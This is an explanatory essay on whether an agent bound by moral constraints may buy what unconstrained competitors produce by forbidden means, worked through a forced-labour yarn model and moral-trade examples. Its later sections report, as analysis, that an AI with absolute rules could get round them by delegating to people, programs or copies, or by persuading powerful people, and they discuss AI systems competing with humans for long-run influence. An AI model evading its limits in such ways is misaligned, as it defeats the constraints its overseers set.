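# Buying What One May Not Do: Moral Constraints, Trade and Complicity

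## The problem of competing under moral limits

People, firms and states that refuse to exploit, deceive or steal often have to compete with others that are willing to. Suppose two mills in the same town each spin yarn and weave it into cotton cloth to sell. The first mill pays its spinners a wage they are free to turn down. The second locks its spinners in and pays them next to nothing, so its cloth costs less to make. It can undercut the first mill, or charge the same price and spend the extra profit on new looms. If nothing else changes, the second mill grows faster, and after some years it may make most of the town's cloth.

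The owner of the first mill does not have to shut down. She can close her spinning room, buy yarn from the second mill for less than it cost her to spin, and go on weaving with paid weavers. Her cloth then costs less to make, and she has forced nobody to work. But the savings may not be enough to keep her in business, and it is unclear whether her refusal to force people to work still means anything if she pays another mill to do it.

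She is a constrained agent, meaning that she obeys at least one moral limit her competitors ignore. The other mill is an unconstrained agent, the forced labour is the forbidden act, and the yarn is a tainted good. Her handicap is the extra cost she bears, or the growth she gives up, by refusing to do the forbidden act herself. Outsourcing means getting the benefit of that act from somebody else.

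### Refusing an act and wanting less of it

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave her kind of refusal its usual name, a "side constraint", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint is a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than another goal to be weighed against the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives an example in which W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. On Nozick's view, A must not kill B, even though three murders are worse than one, at least in some sense, because A's duty is to refrain from murder, not to minimize the number of murders.

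Nozick's argument starts from what he called "the fact of our separate existences". A person may sensibly accept some pain now to avoid more later, because the same person collects the benefit. When B dies for X, Y and Z, no larger being both bears the loss and collects the benefit. B loses and three other people gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian need not believe in any larger being. She may simply think it rational to reduce harm wherever it falls, and see accepting pain for one's own sake as a special case. So the argument falls short of a proof, and Nozick admitted that his book contained no precise theory of where rights come from.

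Someone could care just as much about murder and reason differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) discusses what Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", the view that violations of rights are bad and that everyone should reduce the total. On that view, A should kill B. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, reply that each agent must obey moral norms but has no duty to maximize how often people obey them.

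Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, offers a test for telling these views apart. A moral view contains a constraint against some kind of act if it forbids one such act even when that act would prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. Another, easily overlooked agent wants to minimize the number of her *own* violations. She would not murder to stop two strangers from murdering, but unlike Nozick's agent, she would murder today if that were the only way to keep herself from murdering twice next year.

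Each of them would reason differently as owner of the first mill. An owner under a side constraint against forcing people to work will not lock the doors, but whether she may buy the yarn depends on whether another constraint covers buying. An owner who wants less forced labour in the world would lock her own doors for a year if that reliably bankrupted a worse mill across the river. If her order for yarn led to more spinners being locked in, she would consider buying about as bad as locking them in herself. If the other mill would have spun the same amount anyway, she would see nothing wrong with buying. An owner who counts only her own acts of forcing would not count buying the yarn among them, whatever happens at the other mill.

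The problem also depends on how firm the constraint is. Nozick left open whether rights give way when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror". Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely", since his reasons may show that people have some protection against being used for the good of others without showing that the protection is total. Portmore considers a constraint with a built-in exception, under which nobody may murder an innocent person except to save at least 1,000 lives. A constraint like that stops binding once the handicap it imposes becomes a catastrophe. It would still bind a mill owner facing bankruptcy, but it might not bind a country facing conquest, which could then do the forbidden act itself and would have no need to outsource it.

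An economist might doubt that moral constraints affect behaviour any differently from ordinary preferences. If a shopper gives up grapes because she thinks the growers exploit farm workers, we could simply say that she dislikes those grapes, as she might dislike sour ones. Rabin (1995) examined this question with a small model in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*. Eating the grapes is worth *v* to the shopper, a number between 0 and 1. She believes with probability *q* that the workers are harmed, and that harm would count for 1. A shopper with moral preferences buys when *q* is no greater than *v*. A shopper under a moral rule buys when *q* is no greater than a fixed limit *y*, and then she enjoys the grapes in full. If *y* equals *v*, the two shoppers buy on the same occasions, as long as their beliefs don't change.

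The two shoppers differ when someone offers to tell them, for free, whether the grapes are clean. Let *v* and *y* both be 0.5 and let *q* be 0.4. Without the information, the shopper with moral preferences expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from buying. With it, she buys only if the grapes are clean, which has a probability of 0.6, so she expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and wants to be told. The rule-follower would rather not be told, because she gets the full 0.5 without the information and would expect only 0.3 with it.

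"People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints," Rabin writes. His rule-follower is not quite Nozick's agent. She wants the grapes and sees morality as an obstacle, whereas Nozick's A sees that B is not his to use. But a firm competing to survive is probably more like Rabin's shopper, and paying someone else to do what it may not do itself is an obvious way around a rule.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

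Whether scruples put an agent at a disadvantage in the long run depends on whether it could otherwise have kept up. An old argument about keeping up comes from game theory, where it is called strategy stealing because one player copies the other's strategy. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make an opening move and then use the winning method herself.

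The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to a contest for long-run influence between humans and AI systems that do not share their values. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. He meant *flexible* influence, which, like money, its holder can later use for whatever purpose she likes.

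In Christiano's example, AI systems with other values hold 1% of the world's resources and humans hold 99%. Jessica Taylor's argument divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, and the contest is close to zero-sum, with a fixed total of influence to share out, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and the humans together keep 99%. The humans must be able and willing to do what the AI does, but they need not be cleverer than it. Christiano explained in the comments under his post that he meant the assumption that humans can match the AI in this way as a premise one might adopt for the sake of argument, and much of the post lists eleven ways it could fail.

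The eleventh is that people want other things besides influence over the distant future. If the AI spends its whole 1% on gaining influence and the humans spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI does about one eleventh of the spending and may end up with roughly a tenth of the influence. Christiano thought such a loss would happen only once and would not change the basic dynamics. He was more concerned about people who mind *how* they acquire resources, because an agent without such scruples could outcompete them. If the scruples are strong, the assumption probably fails, unless the majority can agree to suppress anyone who lacks them.

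His distinction makes sense because someone who spends part of her income on other things has a smaller stake but can invest it as well as anybody, whereas someone with scruples about acquisition may earn a lower return on every coin she invests. If the two mills start out equal and the first grows at 3% a year while the second grows at 5%, the first will be half the size of the second after 36 years and will keep shrinking relative to it.

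The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the assumption in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco on whether goodness can compete. He set apart races that leave everybody worse off, such as arms races, because all sides have a reason to agree to stop. He worried more about a rival with no wish to stop. His main example is an imaginary agent he called a locust, which wants only to grow and would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. He also described other ways the assumption can fail. One is that deontological constraints prevent the good agent from lying, cheating and stealing, while its competitor will do all three. He listed separately the case where the most competitive strategy creates, or risks creating, something the good agent thinks bad in itself, such as suffering or tyranny.

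A mill owner may be held back by a rule about her own conduct or by concern for the spinners' suffering. For a single mill the two will often coincide, but trade affects them differently. Buying yarn spun in someone else's mill may allow her to keep the rule, but it only moves the suffering elsewhere.

A critic of the assumption built a small game in which an agent that follows no rule of conduct loses purely because it cares about outcomes. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A goes first and can press a button, pass or surrender. The button has a 40% chance of ruining both players and otherwise gives A the win. If A passes, B gets the same choices with the roles reversed, and if B also passes, each has an even chance of winning. B would press, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5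 × 3 = 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Hiring someone else to press the button would not help A, because the chance of ruin would still be 40%.

Carlsmith's answer to such failures was to prevent or restrain the competition. He called this scary because it requires a great deal of control over which agents may exist and how far they may grow. In reply to a question, he also allowed that the disadvantage depends on the rival. An agent with bad aims may have scruples of its own, and against that agent a constraint is no disadvantage. This helps little when there are many competitors, since a single one without scruples can pull ahead.

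### Buying instead of doing

Outsourcing would be a milder remedy than policing competitors. The constrained agent follows its own rule, lets unconstrained agents do what they were already going to do, and buys the result. If the sellers compete for its business, they should pass on part of what they save by the forbidden act as lower prices, which reduces the constrained agent's disadvantage.

The complicity objection is that the buyer pays for the wrong and so bears some responsibility for it. If the owner refused to use forced labour because she wanted no part in it, then ordering the yarn defeats the purpose of her refusal, even though she still bears the inconvenience of refusing.

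Deontological theories give some support to both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which each person's first duty is to keep her own agency free of moral taint. On one version, enabling another person's evil does not count as causing it. A man might then be permitted to drive terrorists to the policeman they mean to kill, if they would otherwise kill his family, though he might not be permitted to shoot the policeman himself. That seems to leave room for the mill owner to buy the yarn. But the driver needs a good enough reason, and saving money on yarn is a much weaker reason than saving one's family. The same entry reports the objection that so much concern with one's own moral record has "a narcissistic flavor".

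What is for sale also matters, and it differs between the forbidden acts. Exploitation yields cheap goods. Yarn can be made before anyone orders it, and the buyer need never speak to the wrongdoer about how the spinners live. Deception yields information or influence. An investigator who lies to get into a company's files can sell what he finds there to more than one buyer. Influence is harder to produce in advance. A smear campaign has to favour a particular candidate, so whoever wants one will usually have to commission it, which is harder to excuse than buying something already made. Seizure yields the resource itself, such as land, ore or money, and the person it was taken from can claim that it is still hers. The spinners can claim wages and damages, but they usually don't own the yarn.

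The proposal rests on a claim about prices and the objection on a claim about morals, so they need different kinds of evidence. A price model can be used to work out how much of the handicap a purchase removes and who keeps the rest, but deciding whether the purchase is permissible takes moral argument. Religious authorities and judges have also had to decide who may use the proceeds of whose wrongdoing. Their rulings do not prove that a line is in the right place, but they show where people settling real disputes have drawn one. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether people behave worse when they can delegate wrongdoing to someone else, and whether onlookers blame them less for it. For the owner who wants less forced labour in the world, the most important evidence is from actual markets, which may show whether buying tainted goods leads to more of the forbidden act and refusing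 them leads to less.

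## How much lost ground trade can recover

The mill owner's gain from buying yarn depends on its price and on who sells it. In a small model with invented numbers, each bolt of cloth earns R after every cost except the yarn. The yarn for one bolt costs c to spin with forced labour and k with paid labour, and it sells at a price p between the two. An owner who spins with paid labour bears a handicap of k − c on every bolt. If she buys yarn instead, she saves k − p, so trade recovers the fraction (k − p)/(k − c) of her handicap.

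Suppose R is 10, c is 2 and k is 6, and each mill weaves one bolt. Without trade she earns 4 and her rival earns 8, so her handicap is 4. If she trades at a price of 3, she earns 7 and recovers three quarters of the handicap, but at a price of 5 she earns 5 and recovers only a quarter.

If she buys the yarn from her rival, the rival earns p − c on it, in addition to the 8 it still earns on its own cloth. At a price of 3, she earns 7 and the rival earns 9. At a price of 5, she earns 5 and the rival earns 11, so she earns more than before but is further behind the rival.

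| Price of yarn | Buyer's profit | Rival's profit if it sells the yarn | Rival's profit if an outsider sells it | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 4.67 | 5.33 | 10.67 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Trade raises the two mills' combined profit from 12 to 16, because yarn that used to cost 6 to spin now costs 2. The price determines only how the mills divide the extra 4. She had a third of the profits before, so to keep her share she needs at least a third of the extra 4, which means a price of about 4.67 or less. If both mills reinvest their profits in new looms every year, she needs a price of 4 or less to keep the gap between their growth rates from widening. The growth rates are equal only at a price of 2, where the rival earns nothing on the sale.

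### Who is selling

A rival that cares only about its share will therefore never sell at a price that helps her catch up, because any price that raises her share lowers its own. If she also cares only about her share, no price can satisfy both of them, so they won't trade even though a sale could make both richer.

Agents are even harder to deal with when having all of a resource is worth more than twice as much to them as having half. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. It would rather take a 50% chance of getting all the matter within reach than accept half for certain, because half the matter is worth only a quarter as much to it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Firms close to a monopoly may be a more common example, since a mill that has all of a town's trade can also raise the price of cloth.

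Competition between suppliers can lead them to sell, even if all of them care only about their share of the profits. Suppose the town has two mills that lock their spinners in and one that does not, earning 8, 8 and 4. If one of the locked mills sells yarn to the third mill's owner at 5, the profits become 11, 8 and 5. The seller and the buyer both gain share, while the other locked mill drops from 40% of the profits to 33%. That mill then has a strong reason to offer her yarn at 4.50 next time. The two can go on undercutting each other until the price reaches 2 and all three mills earn 8. Each locked mill would keep a larger share if neither sold to her, but each would have to trust the other not to sell.

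A supplier that wants money and does not mind who else has it will sell at any price above 2. The difference p − c is effectively its fee for breaking her rule on her behalf. If the supplier weaves no cloth itself, the gap between her and her rival always narrows, from 4 to p − 2. But the supplier grows as well. At a price of 5 it earns 3 on every bolt, so with ten customers like her it earns 30 while each of them earns 5, and it could use that money to buy looms and weave cloth itself.

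She has then recovered some ground if her mill is trying to survive against one rival. But in a contest like Christiano's, between groups with different values, the supplier's profit counts for the other side. At a price of 5, the rival and the supplier together earn 11 of the 16, which is what the rival earned when it sold the yarn itself, so the break-even price is again about 4.67.

The price can also rise once she has closed her spinning room. If reopening it would add 2 to the cost of each bolt's yarn, the supplier can charge almost 8, leaving her with about 2, half of what she earned before she began buying. A supplier that is also a competitor can wait for a bad year and refuse to sell at all. She could protect herself by spinning half her yarn and buying the other half at 3. She would then recover three eighths of her handicap instead of three quarters, but she would still be able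 to leave the supplier.

### What no supplier can sell

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard does none of the guarding, but the guarding still serves the parent's concern for the children. Carlsmith was thinking of AI systems that work for humans, but the distinction also supports outsourcing in general. Someone unwilling to do part of the work that competing requires might pay others to do it and still decide what the winnings are used for. This works for yarn because yarn is a product that can be sold, but other winnings are harder to transfer.

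In a race for land, one settler might refuse to drive off the people already living there while another does it at once. The first settler can buy land from the second afterwards, but he will charge what it is worth to her, which may be far more than it cost him to seize. Competition between mills lowers the price of yarn because each mill can spin more, but nobody can make more river frontage. If she has no other permitted way to get the land, k no longer limits the price, and he can ask for nearly all of R.

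Victory is even harder to buy. An army that can conquer a country for a client can often keep it for itself, and a client too weak to win alone would struggle to make the army hand it over. If the constrained state is the target, the aggressor can sell it only a promise to stop, and buying that promise means paying tribute.

Deceit yields information that can be sold, but it also yields trust, which stays with whoever won it. Suppose a mill wins loyal customers by falsely claiming that its cloth is waterproof. An honest owner who buys the brand must either repeat the claim, which is the forbidden act, or lose the customers. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes a similar case among companies during the technology bubble. Companies that manipulated their reported earnings pushed up their share prices, which let them raise money cheaply and pay for takeovers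 in shares. An honest company couldn't buy this advantage from a dishonest one, and was more likely to be taken over by a company with overpriced shares.

A constraint can also win trust that unconstrained agents lack. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who each choose an AI agent to deal with others on their behalf. One kind of AI can only cooperate, while the other leaves its user free to cheat. Some of the people are conditional cooperators, who would cooperate if they expected the same in return but cannot tell who else is like them. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each person 3 points and mutual cheating gives each 1, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 points from mutual cooperation, they will cooperate only when they expect others to do so at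 least half the time.

An AI that visibly cannot cheat removes their doubt. But selfish people can also see that it cannot cheat, and they exploit it. They earn more, their type becomes more common, and in the long run nobody uses the cooperative AI. This can change if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is free to cheat. Ao and Wu show that there is then an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, adopts the cooperative AI and neither type has an advantage. In other equilibria, selfish people still gain.

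A constrained agent that outsources by buying from wrongdoers gives up the chance to shut them out by refusing to deal. If its partners trust it because it stays clear of wrongdoing, it may also lose their trust.

### When competition drives out ethical conduct

So far each bolt has earned 10 before the cost of yarn. In a competitive market, mills with cheap yarn would cut their prices to win customers, and R would fall. If it fell to 6, an owner with paid spinners would earn nothing.

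Shleifer uses falling prices of this kind to explain how misconduct spreads. His proprietor values ethical conduct but treats it as a normal good, one that people buy more of as they get richer. When competitors cut their costs through misconduct, prices fall, her income falls with them, and she spends less on being ethical. If one firm hires children and lowers its prices, the others must do the same or go out of business, or at least find ethical conduct harder to afford. Some bribery spreads this way too. An importer who bribes an official to overlook a tariff has lower costs than one who pays the tariff. But a bribe for a permit that a firm was already entitled to only adds to its costs, so the firm has a reason to report it.

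Buying tainted yarn restores some of the income of a proprietor like this, which leaves her more to spend on other scruples. Shleifer thought protests could influence Nike because its famous name earned it more than it needed to survive. He thought a subcontractor that refused to hire children and waited for shoppers to care would go under. But he was talking about children whom Nike might hire "either on its own or through subcontractors", so he would probably count buying the yarn as part of the decline.

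He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, both through what people buy and through law enforcement. He may be right about societies, but a particular firm might not last long enough to benefit.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the idea that tougher competition by itself makes firms behave worse. In their model, a firm's owner chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, *a*. She cares about profit and, with weight α, about the good she does, which is W(*a*) for each unit sold. Better conduct can raise the unit cost, C(*a*), and can put off customers who benefit from bad conduct, so she must lower her price by φ(*a*) to keep them. She chooses the level at which αW′(*a*) = C′(*a*) + φ′(*a*), where each prime marks the effect of a slight improvement in conduct.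 The intensity of competition does not appear in this equation.

Suppose that heating the spinning room adds 1 to the cost of each bolt and that the owner values the spinners' comfort at 1.50 a bolt. If she sells a hundred bolts, heating costs her 100 and is worth 150 to her. If competition cuts her sales to ten, heating costs 10 and is worth 15, so she still heats the room. Tougher competition makes customers easier to lose, which tempts her to save on heating, but it also reduces the profit on each customer, so she has less to gain by keeping them. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that the two effects cancel exactly if her moral concern and the cost of good conduct both grow in proportion to sales and she is free to change her price.

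She loses that freedom when she can't afford a loss. If mills with cold spinning rooms push the price of cloth down to their own costs, she loses 1 on every bolt. She would accept the loss, since she values the heating at 1.50, but she will run out of money. Dewatripont and Tirole show that in markets where customers gain from misconduct or are deceived by it, every firm's conduct approaches that of the least ethical profit-seeking firm as competition becomes intense. They call this a "race to the supplier ethical bottom", and one profit-seeking newcomer is enough to start it in an industry of non-profits. They cite research showing that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones gave financial results more weight in decisions about managers' pay and replacement. Regulated prices can do similar damage, since doctors who may not compete on fees can still compete by handing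 out sick notes and opioids more freely.

Most owners in the model trade ethics against profit at some rate. Dewatripont and Tirole also consider a deontological owner who cares about the act itself, regardless of how many units she sells. Competition makes her behave worse if it leaves each surviving firm selling more, because misconduct becomes more profitable while her objection to it stays the same. She behaves better if competition brings in new firms and each sells less. But even she would give way for enough money. A firm under a strict side constraint would keep its conduct the same and close once it could no longer cover its costs.

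Buying the yarn postpones that moment. With R at 5, an owner who spins her own yarn for 6 loses money on every bolt. If she buys yarn at 3, she earns 2 per bolt, while her rival earns 3. Outsourcing is therefore worth most where competition is harshest. But if every scrupulous owner in town stays in business this way, forced labour will spin all the town's yarn, just as it would if nobody there had any scruples.

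### Buyers who mind the harm itself

For an owner who minds the spinners' suffering, and not only her own conduct, the saving of k − p overstates what she gains.

Writers on the long-run future call this kind of burden a "disvalue penalty". It is the harm, as the agent itself judges it, that the agent would have to be responsible for to produce as much as it can of what it values. Suppose two groups both value pleasure, but only one minds suffering. If growing as fast as possible causes 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of pleasure, the group that minds suffering has a penalty of 2/10, while the other has a penalty of zero even though it would cause just as much suffering.

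In the yarn model, let *h* be the amount the owner would pay to prevent one bolt's worth of forced spinning, and let *s* be the extra forced spinning, in bolts' worth, that each purchase causes. She then gains k − p − *sh* from each purchase. With *h* at 4 and a price of 3, she gains 3 if her purchases change nothing at the other mill, gains 1 if every two purchases cause one extra bolt's worth of forced spinning, and loses 1 if every purchase does.

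If *s* is 1, buying is worse for her than locking her own doors, because the spinners suffer just as much and she pays 3 for yarn she could have forced out of them for 2.

She might hope to buy now, outgrow the mills that use force, and put things right later. Someone who only has to decide how to spend her wealth can grow first and decide later, but waiting doesn't work when the growth itself involves harm. Compensation might help the spinners later, but it would not give them back their years in the mill.

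### Paying suppliers to refrain

She could instead spend her money on getting the other mill to unlock its doors. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses that name for exchanges made possible by differences in moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul cares about global poverty but not about animals. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and he agrees to give up meat. Each thinks the deal makes the world better. Ord also counts paying somebody to stop eating meat as moral trade.

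Paul gives up little in his deal with Victoria because he already enjoys many vegetarian dishes. The locked mill would give up much more, since it saves 4 on every bolt and would need at least 4 to switch to paid spinners. If the owner pays that out of her profit of 4, she has nothing left while her rival still has 8, so the forced labour stops but the gap between their profits doubles. Moral trade can therefore remedy the harm, but it won't recover lost ground unless she can offer something that she can easily give up and that her rival values highly.

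Countries sometimes have such things to offer. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc discusses a Norway that cares about labour standards only at home. This Norway can import goods that Brazilians make more cheaply under lower standards, which amounts to outsourcing on a national scale. If Norwegians come to care about Brazilian workers too, they may object to those imports, but Norway can then offer Brazil easier access to its market in return for better standards. Money can also work. In 1987 the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 debt-for-nature swaps have followed.

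An agent that is losing ground should probably bargain early. Tomasik argues that when groups with different values compromise, each gets roughly what its chances of winning an all-out fight would justify. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each group has a 50% chance of winning, an outcome it values at 100, so fighting is worth 50 to each. A deal that removes much of the suffering but keeps the animals the ecologists care about most might be worth 60 to both. If the welfarists' chance of winning were later to fall to 20%, fighting would be worth 80 to the ecologists, and they would turn down the same deal.

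According to Ord, the main practical obstacle is trust. Each side needs to know that the other is keeping its promise, and receipts or money in escrow can help. An agent that will not lie or break promises has an advantage because others can take its word. But the payer also has to believe that the other side would have gone on with the act if she had not paid, and no contract can guarantee this, since Paul, for example, might have been about to give up meat anyway.

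Pelc tested how people feel about such deals in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. In these deals, political opponents, or people on opposite sides of the abortion debate, would drop their opposing donations and support a neutral cause. Majorities were willing, though people with stronger views were less so. The main practical concern was whether the other side would keep its word. Some people dislike putting a price on their principles at all. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they may give it up in exchange for another sacred value.

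Offering to pay people to stop doing something can also give others a reason to start. Ord imagines a man who thinks animals have no moral value and takes up eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people who believed their offers made things worse would stop making them. But this is reassuring only if people can tell when their offers make things worse, and the mill owner may not know whether a mill locked its doors to save money or to get a payment from her.

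Suppose she would pay up to 6 a bolt to free the spinners. A mill that saves 4 by using force can demand 6 from her, and so can a mill that saves nothing by using force and locks its doors only as a threat. She could protect herself by announcing that she will never pay, but then she could not help spinners whose employer would have accepted 4. If an owner's rule covers only her own conduct, nobody can get money out of her by mistreating other people.

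## Whether a ban on doing something also bans paying for it

Others can still make money from such an owner by charging her for the act she refuses to do herself. Participants in an online discussion about decision theory imagined an agent that does as much good as it can, except that it never kills anyone with its bare hands. They asked whether this rule made the agent vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it where it started but with less money.

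One participant proposed killing on the agent's behalf for a fee. Suppose a killing would prevent a disaster, and the agent values the result at 10 even after counting the victim's death. An agent with no rule against killing would do it and keep the full 10. If a rule forbids only killing by the agent itself, it will pay someone else up to 10 to do it, so the victim dies anyway and the killer may collect most of the gain.

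Another participant answered that this is no money pump, since each fee buys the agent something it values more than the money. A man with a rule against hauling water will pay someone to deliver it, and he is better off for having the water. His rule limits him much as being unable to fly does, and we do not usually say that airlines exploit people who cannot fly. The participant who had proposed the fee cared less about whether to call this a money pump than about a hostile party that could cheaply set up one such situation after another and collect each time. That is a real danger for an agent with enemies, but the mill owner has less to fear, because her supplier was using forced labour before she came along and did not create her problem in order to sell her the solution.

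A defender of the agent pointed out that it could also have a rule against paying others to do what it may not do itself, so that less principled competitors could not easily profit from its scruples. The defender also thought that a constraint can pay for itself once other people know about it. People like dealing with an agent that never says anything it doesn't believe, and the extra business might easily be worth more than the agent occasionally spends on hiring someone else to lie.

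These two points conflict somewhat. Customers who know that the agent hires liars can rely on what the agent tells them, but they have to find out who is paying everyone else who speaks in its favour. The defender partly admitted this by adding that customers must ask the right questions. Customers don't need to make these checks if the agent also refuses to pay for lies, so a reputation for honesty is probably most valuable to an agent that neither lies nor pays others to lie.

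### Wording the wider rule

An agent that wants to obey both a ban on killing and a ban on paying for killing has to decide what counts as paying for it. Rabbis who rule on asking others to work on the Sabbath have to draw a similar line, and it is hard to draw one that causes no problems.

The broadest wording would forbid any action that leads, however indirectly, to a killing, which would leave an agent almost nothing it could do. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, recounts an argument by the philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill that reaches a similar result. Ordinary actions slightly change when couples conceive, and so which children come to exist. Whoever helps to cause a person's existence also helps to cause everything that person later does, including any harm. If causing harm is much worse than failing to do good, and also worse than letting harm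 happen, then everyone ought to do as little as possible. D'Alessandro favours a reply by Unruh, who holds that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour raises nobody's risk of harm in advance. A trip to the shops raises nobody's risk in this sense, but an order for yarn might if the mill locks more spinners in to fill it.

The broad wording also leaves the mill owner open to blackmail. Someone could threaten to lock up a spinner if she opens for business tomorrow, so that opening would lead to forced labour. If she treats that result as infinitely bad, she will pay any price to make him withdraw the threat, even if she thinks he is almost certainly bluffing. A stranger could even claim to have put a curse on her that will make her lock up a spinner herself, and offer to lift it for a fee. She can avoid this by treating forced labour as very bad but not infinitely bad,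 but then she is weighing it against other things, which a side constraint was supposed to rule out.

A narrowly worded ban would forbid only direct payment for the forbidden act. Someone bound by it could then buy the locked mill's yarn through a merchant. New firms might also appear that outsiders cannot inspect for forced labour. Rabin's rule-follower would probably buy from them, since she would rather not learn whether her grapes are clean.

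A compromise would forbid an action only if the agent knows that its chance of leading to a killing exceeds some threshold, perhaps 1%. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a more careful rule. The agent multiplies the seriousness of each possible breach of duty by its probability, adds up the results and rounds the total. The agent then chooses the action with the best rounded score, breaking ties by weighing ordinary benefits and harms. Driving to the supermarket carries a tiny risk of killing someone, but the risk rounds to zero, so the driver may go if the trip is worth it. Because the rule rounds the total and not the probability, a small chance of killing a billion people can still count when the same chance of killing one person does not.

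Barrington notices that someone could get round this by splitting one forbidden act into many small risks. Suppose each order for yarn has a 1% chance of leading the supplier to lock in one more spinner, and the mill owner rounds to the nearest tenth. The risk from each order, 0.01, rounds to zero, so she may place a hundred orders even though together they lock in one more spinner on average. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has already taken some risk. The owner could do something similar by keeping a running total, which would reach 0.06 with her sixth order and round up to 0.1. This would stop her from placing a hundred orders, but the same harm could still occur if a hundred buyers each placed one.

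The participants in the online discussion considered another remedy, in which the agent would refuse any deal that lets unprincipled agents exploit it because of its principles. This would not require tracing causes. One participant liked the idea and imagined a filter that reviews each planned action and blocks whatever looks like exploitation, but accepted that a clever enough opponent could find deals the filter would miss. The participant who first stated the remedy was unsure how to define "exploit".

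The result depends on what counts as exploiting the owner. In the yarn model, a bolt's worth of yarn costs 2 to spin with forced labour. If exploiting her means making a profit from her scruples, a supplier that charges 3 exploits her and one that charges 2 does not. She would have to refuse the yarn priced at 3 but could buy the yarn priced at 2, although the spinners are locked up in both cases. She would also have to refuse an honest mill that charged a little extra for proof that its yarn was made without forced labour. If exploiting her means leaving her worse off than she would be with no deal, none of these suppliers exploits her and she may buy from them all. The remedy works better against a man who locks up spinners only because he expects her to pay for their release, since it was designed to protect her from people who target her and not to protect the spinners.

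Proposals to build absolute constraints into AI systems raise the same difficulty, because an AI can act through people, other programs or copies of itself. Barrington warns that an AI with a rule against killing might make people so miserable that they kill themselves, and concludes that its designers must word the rule to exclude this. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a deontological AI agent that lists enabling a harm among the distinctions that determine when a constraint applies. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that when one agent delegates a task to another, the second may do only what the first has authorized and every other party with a hard limit allows. Authority can shrink with each delegation but never grow, so an AI could not escape its limits by delegating to a subordinate. But a rule about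 delegation does not obviously cover a finished product the AI buys from a stranger. D'Alessandro warns that an AI might regard its successors or copies as its future self and take drastic steps to stop them from breaking its rules. It might also persuade a few powerful people to bring about a result that it may not bring about by force.

### Whose acts the rule is about

The wording would be easier to settle if we knew whose acts a constraint is meant to prevent. Philosophers call a rule agent-relative if it gives each person a different aim. For example, the mill owner's aim is that *she* forces nobody to work, and her rival's is that *he* forces nobody. An agent-neutral rule gives everyone the same aim, in this case that nobody forces anyone to work. Most philosophers think constraints like Nozick's are agent-relative.

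Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, disagrees. In his main case, the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. A deontologist says that you must not. Dougherty suggests that a bystander should also oppose the killing and stop you if possible, even though two people will then die. You can both follow one rule, that everyone should ensure that no one kills to prevent more killings by others. Everyone then shares what Dougherty calls a moral vision. This also answers the complaint that deontologists care too much about keeping their own hands clean, because your reason for not killing is the same as everyone else's reason for wanting you not to.

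Hammerton (2017), in *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, replies that no reading of Dougherty's rule is both agent-neutral and a real constraint. In his example, Tom and Mary are each about to kill someone to prevent more killings, and you can stop them only by doing such a killing yourself, perhaps because the sight would horrify them into stopping. If the rule requires you to guarantee that no such killing ever happens, you cannot follow it. If it applies only when you can prevent all such killings, it does not apply here. If it requires you to keep their number as low as you can, you must kill, which a constraint should forbid. Dougherty could add that you must at least do no such killing yourself, but the rule would then give your own acts special priority, which makes it agent-relative.

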